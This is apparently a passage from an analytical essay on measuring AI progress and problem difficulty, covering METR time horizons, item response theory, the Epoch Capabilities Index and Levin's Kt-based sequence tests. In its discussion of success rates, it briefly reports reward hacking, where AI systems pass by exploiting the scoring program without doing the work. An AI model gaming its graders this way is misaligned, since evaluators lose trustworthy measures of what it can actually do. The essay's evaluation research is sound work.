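Errors in the human times may partly explain a b below 1, since, as Hilton points out, noise in those times flattens the curve. Suppose a system has b = 1 and a true 50% horizon of 100 minutes, but half the recorded times are four times too long and half are four times too short. Tasks recorded at 25 minutes then really take either about 6 minutes, where the system succeeds 94% of the time, or 100 minutes, where it succeeds 50% of the time. Its average success rate on them is 72% instead of 80%. On tasks recorded at 400 minutes, it is 28% instead of 20%. The measured 50% horizon stays at 100 minutes, but the measured 80% horizon falls from 25 minutes to about 14, and a curve fitted through these points would have b near 0.7.

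Noise doesn't obviously explain why b is lower for Claude Opus 4.5 than for all 14 of the older models, which METR tested on much the same tasks. Noise could explain the difference if the times for long tasks are especially unreliable, since those tasks matter most for a system with a long horizon.

Tasks of the same length may also differ in ways that matter to an AI system but not to a person. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on each of these tasks, it would succeed in six out of six runs on only 1.6% of them. A 50% horizon therefore depends mostly on which tasks the system can do, and only partly on chance in each run.

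Hilton notes that constant hazard does not account for a system's ability to recover from small errors, and that his own model does not account for failures on subtasks easier than the hardest one. Recovery seems to matter more than it used to. Kwa and colleagues reviewed samples of failed runs and attributed 12 of 31 failures by a GPT-4 model to repeating actions that had already failed, but only 2 of 32 failures by the later o1. Ord replied to Hilton that he regards constant hazard as "something of a null hypothesis" and expects a better model to outperform it eventually. He suggested multiplying success probabilities that vary between subtasks, which would allow for both many steps and a few hard ones.

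For newly solvable problems, the right-hand column of the table matters most. For an even chance of solving a task ten times longer than its horizon, a system would need about 700 independent attempts if each had a 0.1% chance of success, but only three if each had a 21% chance. These figures assume that every such task has the same chance of being solved. If the 21% consists mostly of tasks that the system always solves, as GPT-5's results would suggest, repeated attempts will add much less. The choice of curve therefore greatly affects a progress model's predictions just beyond the frontier, and knowing the horizon is not enough to tell which curve is right.

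### Whose hours count?

People differ a lot in how long they take to do the same task. Kwa and colleagues timed contractors and regular maintainers on the same small set of issues from METR's code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer. The AI systems succeeded as often as one would predict from the contractors' times, but less often than one would predict from the maintainers' times. An eight-hour horizon on METR's scale might therefore correspond to between about half an hour and an hour and a half of work for someone who knows the code well. METR recommends thinking of its hours as the time a new hire or freelance contractor would need.

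This helps to explain a large gap between METR's results and companies' figures. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that AI systems reach 80% success on real work tasks that take people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. If the companies' estimates refer to their own experienced staff, a factor of 5 to 18 would explain part of the gap but leave a factor of about two to eight. Real work is also messier than METR's tasks. Even among those tasks, models did worse where feedback was unclear or the environment kept changing, after Kwa and colleagues accounted for task length, but success on these messier tasks had improved at a similar rate.

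The choice of whose times to use can change the trend as well as the level. Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues with estimated completion times, and found a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own suite for models from 2024. They suspect that the estimates, which assume someone familiar with the code, are especially far below contractors' times on the easier tasks. If a contractor needs one hour for an easy task and four for a hard one, the step between them is two doublings. If the easy task is instead labelled as 10 minutes and the hard one still as four hours, the same step becomes about 4.6 doublings, and progress looks more than twice as fast.

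METR's averages also leave out people who failed. Of the 558 human attempts on the longer tasks, only 286 succeeded. A task that everyone finishes in two hours gets the same length as one that only one person in ten finishes, if that person also takes two hours. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that taking failed attempts into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic timing error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If so, long tasks would look too short, and the true horizon would be growing faster than the published one.

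Fewer tasks have measured times as tasks get longer, mainly because of the cost. If five people each spent 40 hours on every task, all the human hours in METR's original study would cover about 12 tasks. The November 2026 update includes week-long tasks, but the lengths of its longest tasks are estimates, so any errors in them directly affect the time horizon.

The success rates depend on judgement too. Some AI systems get a passing score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR flags suspicious runs, and human reviewers decide whether to change their scores. Suppose six runs on a task produce one honest success, two cheats and three failures. The success rate is 50% if the cheats count as successes, 17% if they count as failures and 25% if METR leaves them out. None of these is obviously right, because a system that cheated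 might have solved the task honestly if it had tried.

A more basic problem is that a task can take a long time without being hard. METR tries to exclude the most obvious cases. It would treat 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since many people could share the work. But a coherent task would be rated at eight hours whether it took eight hours of routine steps or seven hours of looking for one idea and an hour of using it.

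Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty for AI changes with human time, without assuming that each doubling of time adds the same amount of difficulty. Difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Any model whose horizon was passing through the 2-to-30-minute range would have seemed to improve unusually fast.

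Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential trends but different absolute horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Even within OpenAI, agents working alone succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. A progress model that uses one horizon for everything will overestimate progress on some problems and underestimate it on others.

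### Estimating human time from AI results

Since timing people is slow and expensive, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, try to work out human times from the results of AI systems. They begin with a table of which models solved which tasks, covering METR's suite and four other benchmarks, with 51% of the entries filled in. Item response theory turns the table into a difficulty score, d, for each task. On METR's tasks, where the human times are available, they then fit a straight line:

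log(human time) = slope × d + intercept

The line fits well, and difficulty for AI accounts for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81). Each extra point of difficulty corresponds to about 2.26 times as much human time. Liu and colleagues estimate the human time for a task that nobody has timed by putting its d into the equation.

Liu and colleagues checked their estimates on two benchmarks with separate data on human times. SWE-bench Verified sorts its tasks into four groups by how long they take people, from under 15 minutes to over four hours, and the estimates rose from each group to the next. The estimates also matched the groups better than those from two language models that had read the task descriptions. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity competition challenges, 92.3% of the estimates were between half and twice the time the first human solver took. But the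 R² was only 0.45, so the method is better at estimating roughly how long a task takes than at distinguishing tasks of similar length.

BRIDGE estimates that the 50% horizon doubles about every six months and is roughly two hours for the best models. This is only partly independent support for METR's trend, though Liu and colleagues present it as independent. The straight line comes from METR's human times, so any stretching or squeezing of METR's scale carries over to BRIDGE's. The estimates for other benchmarks also assume that human time relates to difficulty for AI in the same way there as on METR's software tasks. Fithian's flat stretch and the differences between domains make that assumption doubtful.

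BRIDGE also cannot give a useful time for a task that every model fails. Liu and colleagues dropped such tasks from Cybench because their difficulty scores would have been unreliable. People can still be timed on those tasks as long as someone can finish them, so human time is the more useful measure just beyond the frontier. An open problem has no finished attempt to time. Andrew Wiles worked for about seven years on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but mathematicians had been trying for more than 350 years, and most people given seven years would have failed. Before Wiles succeeded, the theorem's human completion time was a censored observation, known only to be longer than the time people had already spent.

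## Can hardness be inferred from which systems succeed?

A problem that most systems fail is probably harder than one that most solve, and we can infer this without measuring how long either takes. Item response theory (IRT) turns this observation into a scale. Psychologists use it to analyse exams and aptitude tests, and AI researchers use it to estimate how able systems are and how difficult tasks are from a record of which systems solved which tasks.

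### From a table of results to a scale

The record is a table with a row for each system and a column for each item, meaning a question or task. A made-up example with three systems and four items looks like this.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | solved | failed | failed | failed |
| System B | solved | solved | failed | failed |
| System C | failed | solved | solved | failed |

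The simplest version of IRT, which Georg Rasch published in 1960, gives each system one number, its ability, and each item one number, its difficulty. The chance that a system solves an item depends only on the gap between the two:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A system with ability 1 has a 73% chance of solving an item of difficulty 0 and a 12% chance of solving one of difficulty 3. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

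Nobody observes the abilities or difficulties directly. For any guesses at their values, the formula gives the probability of each entry in the table, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole table, called the likelihood. Fitting the model means finding the values that maximize the likelihood. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would not change the predictions, so researchers have to fix the zero point, for instance by setting the average ability to zero.

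Many researchers add a third number, the slope, which sets how sharply an item separates weak systems from strong ones:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

When items have different slopes, their ranking by hardness can depend on which system attempts them. Suppose one item has difficulty 0 and slope 0.5, and another has difficulty 1 and slope 2. A system with ability −1 solves the first 38% of the time and the second 2% of the time. A system with ability 3 solves the first 82% of the time and the second 98% of the time. The second item is therefore much harder than the first for the weaker system but easier for the stronger one.

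### Joining benchmarks together

Many benchmarks come with only average scores, without results for individual items. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats each benchmark as a single item. It uses the formula with a slope, but replaces the chance of success with the model's average score. A benchmark's difficulty is then the capability at which a model would score 50%, and its slope reflects how widely its tasks vary in difficulty.

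Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Models that took several benchmarks let us compare models that never took the same one. Suppose model X scores 88% on an old benchmark and 12% on a new one, and both have a slope of 1. X must be 2 units above the old benchmark's difficulty and 2 below the new one's, so the benchmarks are 4 units apart. If model Y took only the new benchmark and scored 50%, it is 2 units more capable than X and should score about 98% on the old one. In practice the slopes are unknown too, so a reliable link between benchmarks needs many shared models. Ho and colleagues left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

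They set the scale's zero point and unit size by giving WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. They suggest reading the scale in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps" or converting it to METR's time horizon, which the scale predicts well (R² = 0.85).

Ho and colleagues tested the method by repeatedly holding back a tenth of the scores and predicting them from the rest. The predictions accounted for 86% of the variation, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. This is good for such a simple method. But the held-back scores belonged to models and benchmarks with plenty of other results, so predicting them is easier than predicting how the next generation of models will do on a benchmark that every current model fails.

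The fit is also least informative at the bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues tried replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it predicted the held-back scores equally well (R² of 0.868, compared with 0.864 for the S-curve). But a model far below a benchmark's difficulty always has some small chance of success on the S-curve, and none on the straight line. The scores collected so far do not show which is right, though the difference matters a great deal for problems just beyond the frontier.

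A single capability number also doesn't capture a model's particular strengths and weaknesses. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that tests working out where a photograph was taken. They also cite Greg Burnham's analysis of much the same data, which found a second dimension of ability that he called "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and maths.

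### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI, where three of the five Rosetta Stone researchers work, publishes a regularly updated version of this scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). By mid-2026 the index combined 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Those two models are 0.84 units apart on the original scale, so one original unit equals about 24 ECI points.

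An ECI value means little until it is converted back into benchmark scores. In an example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 mini on its medium setting has an ECI of about 142. It scored 78% on a mock school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems.

According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best models without such reasoning gained 6 points a year. The highest value rose from 136.6 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a width equal to about five and a half months of progress at 14 points a year.

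An earlier analysis from Epoch AI estimates that progress sped up in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. Ho and colleagues found a similar break in their own data. But when they ran their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time. The break is more convincing because METR's time horizons began growing faster at around the same time.

What the index cannot settle is whether equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of progress. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), a proposal for a different kind of AI test, notes that the units of IRT scales are a matter of some controversy. A change of notation shows why. If A is the exponential of a system's ability and B is the exponential of an item's difficulty, Rasch's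 formula becomes

P = A / (A + B)

This is the Bradley–Terry form that Hilton used for task length. Growth by a fixed number of points a year becomes growth by a fixed percentage a year, but the predictions are exactly the same, so we cannot use the data to choose between the two descriptions. People's impressions don't match the scale especially well. Ho and colleagues remark that many people found the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 less impressive than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but on their scale the later step was larger (1.0 units, compared with 0.6), though the estimate for GPT-3 rests on little data.

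### When every system fails

All three systems failed item 4 in the table at the start, and such items matter most for newly solvable problems. Suppose results on many other items put the abilities of A, B and C at 0, 1 and 2. If item 4 has difficulty 2, the chance that all three fail is 0.88 × 0.73 × 0.50, or 32%. The chance is 82% at difficulty 4, 97% at 6 and 99.6% at 8. It keeps rising with difficulty, so the best-fitting difficulty is infinite.

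The data provide only a lower bound on the item's difficulty. If the difficulty were less than about 0.6, the probability of all three systems failing would be below 5%. This bound is weak, since two of the three systems have abilities well above it. If each system made ten independent attempts and failed them all, the bound would rise to about 3.5, but there would still be no upper bound. The item's difficulty is censored, like the solving time of a program that the tester stopped before it finished.

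Published difficulties for such items are finite because researchers add a prior, an assumption about which difficulties are plausible before seeing the results. A common choice is a bell curve centred on zero. The table shows the most probable difficulty of item 4 for bell curves of different widths, given the same three failures.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Most probable difficulty |
|---|---|
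| 1 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 5.3 |
| No prior | infinite |

The item and the systems are the same in every row. Researchers can estimate the width of the curve from the other items instead of choosing it, which is reasonable if the unsolved items are much like the solved ones. That may well be true of a hard question in a set of exam questions, but there is little reason to think it is true of an open problem in mathematics.

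The prior also can't tell unsolved items apart. If the same systems have made the same number of failed attempts at two items, both get the same estimated difficulty, even if one is an exam question that next month's model will solve and the other is the Riemann hypothesis.

Including a slope in the model makes difficulty even harder to infer. If an item's slope is extremely steep, every system will almost certainly fail it even when its difficulty is barely above the best system's ability. The results therefore can't distinguish a problem that a slightly better system would solve every time from one that is far out of reach.

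Benchmark designers now include such items on purpose. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) gave 24 models ProofGrid, a set of formal-logic tasks that includes challenge tasks none of the models could solve. IRT can rank the models on the other tasks, but estimating how far the unsolved tasks are beyond the models' abilities requires other information.

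The Rosetta Stone scale has a milder version of the same problem. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so most of the scores lie on the flat bottom part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated these benchmarks' difficulty. In that part of the curve, small differences in score correspond to large differences on the scale. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a score of 1% puts a model 4.6 units below the benchmark's difficulty, and a score of 2% puts it 3.9 units below. That gap of 0.7 units is larger than the frontier's gain in a year, which Ho and colleagues estimate at 0.55 units. The gap between scores of 50% and 51% is only 0.04 units.

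This limits what can be inferred from the ECI about a first solution. When a model is the first to score above zero on a benchmark, its ECI should rise, but the size of the rise depends on the benchmark's difficulty, which nobody could estimate while every model scored zero. Epoch AI refits the whole statistical model as results arrive, so the benchmark's estimated difficulty and the models' ECI values all shift afterwards. A specialised system might not affect the index at all, because Epoch AI requires scores on at least four benchmarks. Epoch AI also warns that highly specialised models may get a low ECI despite being very capable in their own field.

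### Can the task description fill the gap?

If the wording of a task gave clues to its difficulty, one could estimate that difficulty before any system had succeeded. Krsteski and Meyer (2026) tested this idea in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, where a rollout is one complete attempt by an agent, and an agent is a model together with the scaffolding that lets it act. They collected 415,470 results from 17 benchmarks covering software, mathematics, web browsing, cybersecurity and office work. Their main analysis uses 5,230 tasks and 497 agents.

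Krsteski and Meyer first fitted Rasch's model to the results, which gave each task a difficulty. They then tried to predict each task's difficulty relative to others in the same benchmark, without using any attempts at that task. For each task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the description and wrote out some reasoning about it. Krsteski and Meyer ran smaller models over this text and recorded how uncertain these models were about each next token (roughly, each next word), because they expected harder tasks to lead to less predictable reasoning. They combined this uncertainty with other features, such as the length and structure of the description.

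Krsteski and Meyer estimate that this takes about 4 million tokens for 100 tasks, compared with 100 million for running agents ten times on each task. The predictions are only modestly accurate by rank correlation, though, which is 1 when the predicted order matches the real order exactly and 0 when the two are unrelated.

| Information used | Other tasks from the same benchmark in training | Benchmark entirely new |
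|---|---|---|
| Length of the description | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| One small model's uncertainty | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| All features together | 0.40 | 0.23 |

In a variant of the test, the method put two tasks from the same benchmark in the right order 68% of the time when it had trained on other tasks from that benchmark, and 60% of the time when it had not. Guessing would give 50%. The results on new benchmarks also varied so much that their average is a poor guide to how the method would do on another one.

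Krsteski and Meyer also show that such a method can easily look better than it is. An earlier study of coding tasks by Chris Ge and colleagues used a measure called AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen failure. On Krsteski and Meyer's data, the fitted difficulties have an AUC of 0.94. But giving every task the same difficulty still yields 0.72, because strong agents succeed more often whatever the task. Giving each task its benchmark's average difficulty yields 0.81, without distinguishing harder tasks from easier ones within a benchmark.

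Krsteski and Meyer report no separate test on tasks that every agent had failed, and a simple one would have shown little. The "true" difficulty of such a task in their data depends on a bell-shaped prior, so a predictor that matched it would partly be matching an assumption. A more useful test would be to fit the model using only agents released before, say, mid-2025, predict the difficulty of the tasks that none of them had solved, and check whether later agents solved the ones predicted to be easier first. Their agents date from 2023 to 2026, so the data for this may already exist.

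Some tasks are also unsolved because they are broken. Krsteski and Meyer looked at a task from SWE-bench Verified that agents solved in only 9% of attempts and that was much harder than its description suggested. OpenAI had flagged the same task in an audit because its instructions left out necessary information. The fitted scale does not distinguish a faulty task from a truly hard one. A large gap between predicted and observed difficulty could help to tell them apart, but two hand-picked examples are weak evidence that it does. The other example was a suspiciously easy task that models may have seen in training.

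### Are the estimates reliable for AI at all?

IRT was developed around human exams, where thousands of people may answer a few dozen questions. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmarks usually have fewer test takers and far more items, and that abilities may be skewed or clustered instead of following a bell curve.

The number of systems tested matters because each item's difficulty is estimated from the results of the systems that attempted it. If 24 systems each have a 50% chance of solving an item, the standard error of its difficulty in Rasch's model is about 0.4 units, even when the systems' abilities are known exactly. With 1,000 such systems, it would be 0.06. If the 24 systems each have only a 5% chance, the standard error is about 0.9, and there is a 29% probability that they all fail, in which case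 the difficulty has no finite estimate. The estimates are therefore worst for the hardest items, which matter most for modelling newly solvable problems.

Jiang and colleagues simulated tables of results using realistic items and abilities derived from six widely used benchmarks, then checked how well four estimation methods recovered the true values. Across 18,000 conditions, they found that the classical methods can become too slow to run on large benchmarks. The faster methods can handle them, but may give unreliable difficulty estimates and rankings when there are few models or when abilities do not follow a bell curve. The simulated tables came from IRT models, so these errors arise even when the theory is correct. Real systems have uneven skills, which could make the errors larger.

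Krsteski and Meyer used variational inference, one of the fast methods in the comparison. They had 497 agents, many more than most studies, but also more than ten times as many tasks, and they had no result for most agent-task pairs. Their difficulty estimates are probably good enough to show that task descriptions contain some information about difficulty. It is harder to say whether the estimate for any single task is accurate.

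One reply to these objections is to check the data before trusting the fit. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) describes four checks. Two measure how often the results contradict Rasch's assumption that abler systems do better on every item and that harder items are harder for every system, and the study sets a maximum of 0.3 for each of these inversion rates. The other two measure how much information the table contains, with a minimum of 0.3 for each. The study also uses repeated attempts by each model on each item, which give a success rate instead of a single pass or failure. These precautions are sensible, but a check that excludes uninformative items will tend to exclude the unsolved ones.

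Another reply is that the method works well for its most common uses. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applied it to 192 models' answers to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks, and reports that 1% to 3% of the questions were enough to predict how models would perform on the full set. This is a real success, but predicting a total score is easier than estimating the difficulty of each question, because errors on individual questions can cancel out in the total. They don't cancel when the aim is to estimate how soon AI could solve one particular problem.

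Jiang criticises careless use of the approach, not the approach itself. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a partly different group, argue in *Position* that a science of AI evaluation needs results for individual items. Such results would also let Ho and colleagues' method work on questions instead of averages. At present, arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in the method's fit, even though the results would be the same.

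*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) gets more information from each answer by extending IRT to use the probabilities that models assign to answers, as well as whether the answers are right. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 10% and one that gives it 0.001% may both fail, but the first is much closer to succeeding. In principle, this could show which of two items is harder even when every system has failed both, which pass-or-fail results cannot do. The method requires knowing the correct answer and having access to the probability the model gives it, so it cannot be used on open problems.

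## Can hardness be read off the problem before anyone has solved it?

Item response theory cannot place a problem on its scale until some system solves it. A measure without that limit would have to come from the problem itself. Many classic computing problems have such a measure, called computational complexity, which describes how the number of steps in a calculation grows with the size of the input, usually written n.

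How much a faster computer helps depends on how quickly the number of steps grows with the size of the input. Suppose a computer can handle inputs up to size 100 in the time available, and a new one is 1,000 times faster. If the number of steps grows as n log n, as in good general sorting methods, the limit rises to about 43,000. If it grows as n², as in simpler sorting methods, the limit rises to about 3,200, and if it grows as 2^n, the limit rises only to 110. A progress model that included this growth rate for every problem could turn a forecast of computing power directly into a forecast of the frontier.

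Complexity results often reveal little about the particular problem someone wants to solve. In the travelling salesman problem, the goal is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. Nobody knows a method that is fast on every possible list. With 85,900 cities, the number of possible routes has more than 380,000 digits, yet *Complexity no Bar to AI* notes that people have solved a case of that size exactly. By 2007, they had also found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible.

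That essay replies to the argument that intractable problems will keep AI from becoming very powerful. Naam once made this argument using the travelling salesman problem as an example. Standard complexity results mostly concern the worst possible input, an exact answer and a method that works in every case, but real tasks seldom require all three. For example, quicksort is usually faster than merge sort in practice, even though it takes about n² steps on the worst lists and merge sort never needs more than about n log n.

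Complexity classes also ignore constant factors. A method that takes 1,000 × n log₂ n steps belongs to a better class than one that takes 2n², but it is slower on lists of fewer than about 6,300 items.

Deep learning lacks even this imperfect measure. Neural networks produce approximate solutions, as Hernandez and Brown point out, and input size is a weak guide to difficulty, since a large photograph of a dog is not much harder to recognise than a small one. Test scores are a poor substitute. Raising accuracy from 89% to 94% and from 94.99% to 99.99% are both gains of five points, but the first cuts errors by less than half and the second cuts them about 500-fold.

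### Program length as well as time

Running time also has a more basic flaw as a measure of how hard a single problem is. For any particular list of cities, some program prints the shortest route almost instantly, because the route is already written into it. Grading by the fastest program would therefore rate every problem with a short answer as easy, because it ignores the work of finding that program, which is what makes the problem hard.

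Levin's Kt, which goes back to work by the computer scientist Leonid Levin in 1973, takes account of this by charging for the length of the program as well as its running time. If a program p is ℓ(p) bits long and produces the answer x in τ(p) steps, then

Kt(x) = the minimum of ℓ(p) + log₂ τ(p), over all programs p that produce x

A program with a long answer written into it is itself long, so it no longer automatically gets the best score. Kolmogorov complexity, a better-known measure, is based only on the length of the shortest program that produces the answer. By that measure, every short theorem has a simple proof, because a short program can go through all possible proofs in order and stop at the first valid one. Such a program might run for longer than the universe has existed, and Kt includes that running time in the score.

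The sum in the formula comes from a procedure called universal search, which runs all possible programs side by side and checks their outputs. In round k, it runs each program of ℓ bits for 2^(k − ℓ) steps, so each extra bit halves a program's share of the time.

Suppose a 20-bit program finds the answer in 1,024 steps, or 2^10. In round 30 it gets 2^(30 − 20) = 1,024 steps, so it finishes. Round 30 takes at most 2^30 steps, about a billion, and all the earlier rounds combined take no more than that. These totals leave out the time spent checking answers, and they assume that no program is the beginning of another, which keeps the programs' shares of a round from adding up to more than the whole. Adding the program's length to the base-2 logarithm of its number of steps gives 20 + 10 = 30 bits, so Kt is at most 30. If a 25-bit program could find the same answer in eight steps, Kt would be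 at most 28, and the search would take about a quarter as long.

No general method for such problems can beat universal search by more than a constant factor, but that constant can be huge. If somebody already has a good method that takes 1,000 bits to write down, universal search may take 2^1,000 times as long as that method. Kt therefore measures how hard a problem is for a searcher who starts with no idea where to look.

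The length of the shortest program depends on the machine that runs it. Switching machines changes that length by at most a fixed number of bits, enough for a translator between the two programming languages. This limit is of little use for ranking problems if the translator takes several thousand bits and the problems' shortest programs differ by only ten.

### A test made of sequences

*Artificiality's First Exam*, a September 2026 study by José Hernández-Orallo, uses a language model as the machine. The original C-test, which he helped create in the 1990s, consisted of letter sequences generated by a very simple computer. For such a computer, the days of the week are an arbitrary string of letters, whereas people and language models have memorized them.

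In the new version, C-test ONE, a program is an instruction in English. Each token's size in bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it, so a token with a probability of 1/8 counts as three bits and one with a probability of about 1/1,000 counts as ten. The number of steps is the number of tokens the model uses. The model also receives the start of the sequence, so the instruction only has to supply information that is missing from those terms.

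Every item in the test starts from a known answer. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fast and cheap Google model, generates a rule and writes out the resulting sequence. The same model then runs the rule several more times, and Hernández-Orallo keeps the item only if every run gives the same terms.

A sequence must also have only one reasonable continuation. The sequence a, b, b, c, c would fail because the next letter could be c, if the nth letter appears n times, or d, if every letter after a appears twice. Gemini generates rival rules, and more of the sequence is shown until every rival needs clearly more bits than the intended rule.

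A small open model, Qwen3-14B, then certifies the item. It receives the start of the sequence with different hints, and the item's Kt is the lowest sum of the hint's bits and the base-2 logarithm of the running time at which it continues the sequence correctly. One item alternates between Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week, beginning "1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday". The 13 visible terms include only four tastes. With no hint, or with the hint "basic tastes", Qwen3-14B went back to "sweet" after the fourth. With the hint "5 basic tastes", it correctly continued with "umami". That hint takes 31.6 bits, and the logarithm of the 1,184 tokens adds 10.2, which gives a Kt of 41.8.

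A weak model can grade items for much stronger ones this way because it only has to follow a hint from a source that already has the rule, rather than find the rule itself. Of the 151 items that Gemini produced, 107 gave consistent sequences, 71 of those had a single reasonable continuation, and Qwen3-14B certified 51.

### How well does Kt predict success?

Hernández-Orallo gave the items to twelve AI systems, from two small open models to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Each had three attempts at every item and had to get all of the next five terms right. The systems did much worse on items with a higher Kt. Over the 51 certified items, the rank correlation between Kt and success rate was −0.79 (95% interval −0.87 to −0.67). He defined a system's ability as the Kt at which its success rate falls to 50%. For the ten systems that also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index,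 ability had a rank correlation of +0.76 with index value.

These are strong results for a difficulty score that uses no information about which of the twelve systems succeeded. It is less clear how much they depend on using Kt, because the number of characters in Gemini's original rule also had a correlation of −0.68 with success, and leaving the running time out of Kt hardly changed its correlation, which became −0.78. Kt had a larger advantage over rule length where it matters most, on the harder half of the items and with the six strongest systems. There, its correlation with success was −0.48, compared with −0.31 for rule length.

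Hernández-Orallo also argues that Kt has meaningful units, since each extra bit doubles the time that universal search would take. This holds for universal search, but the tested systems work differently. Gemini 3.8 Flash has an ability of 143 bits. A blind search at that level could take 2^143 steps, or about 10^43, but Gemini had at most 8,000 tokens for each reply, so it must have recognised most of the pattern instead of searching for it. A ten-bit increase in ability therefore does not mean that a system searches 1,000 times as much, and nobody has yet worked out how these bits relate to training compute.

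The fitted success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest system, drops below one third at 190 bits, and the hardest certified item has a Kt of 380. Hernández-Orallo calls the 190 bits in between a "supra-intelligence window", a range of difficulty that the test can measure but current systems mostly cannot solve. The window contains only ten items. GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of them in a majority of its attempts, which is compatible with a true rate from 3% to 56%. On seven of the ten, none of the six strongest systems succeeded in a majority of its attempts. This shows that people can make and grade puzzles somewhat beyond the frontier of current systems, though the frontier's position on the scale is quite uncertain.

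Hernández-Orallo repeated the certification with two other small models to see how much the choice of machine matters.

| Model used as the machine | Items certified | Correlation of Kt with success | Kt of the tastes item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 51 | −0.79 | 41.8 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 38 | −0.72 | not certified |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 | −0.53 | 74.9 |

The twelve systems ranked in nearly the same order whichever model did the certifying, with rank correlations of 0.92 or more. The abilities measured with different certifying models were also close to proportional, with the values from Qwen3-8B about 1.46 times those from Qwen3-14B. The choice of certifying model therefore seems to matter little for comparing systems, though it matters a lot for individual items. One item had a Kt of 66 bits with Qwen3-14B and 8 with Phi-4-reasoning, which needed no hint, and another had 11 bits with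 Qwen3-14B and 84 with Phi-4-reasoning. A progress model would need these unreliable item values to predict when a particular problem will become solvable.

Every Kt value in the test is also only an upper bound, because the true value is the minimum over all possible hints. Finding that minimum for certain would take the same kind of exhaustive search that Kt is supposed to measure. For the tastes item, the procedure gave two hints lower scores than "5 basic tastes" but never tried them. Those two would probably have failed, since neither mentions tastes, but an item might look hard just because Gemini never produced a good short hint.

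Gemini 3.6 Flash was used in almost every stage, including judging the replies, and it also took the test. It scored 12 bits higher than its value on Epoch's index would predict. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no role in making the test, scored 11 bits above its prediction, so any advantage Gemini gained from its role was probably small. This comparison could not detect a weakness common to all language models. If a sequence has a second natural continuation that a person would notice but no language model would propose, the item stays in the test and a person who gives that continuation is marked wrong.

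### From puzzles to conjectures

An open conjecture cannot go through this procedure, because the procedure begins with an answer. For a mathematical proof, a proof assistant such as Lean could take over the job of checking, so nobody would need to know the proof in advance. Somebody would still need a hint good enough for a small model to complete the proof, and once they had one, the conjecture would no longer be open. (An open problem that a finite search would settle does have an upper bound, the cost of that search, but it is often astronomical.)

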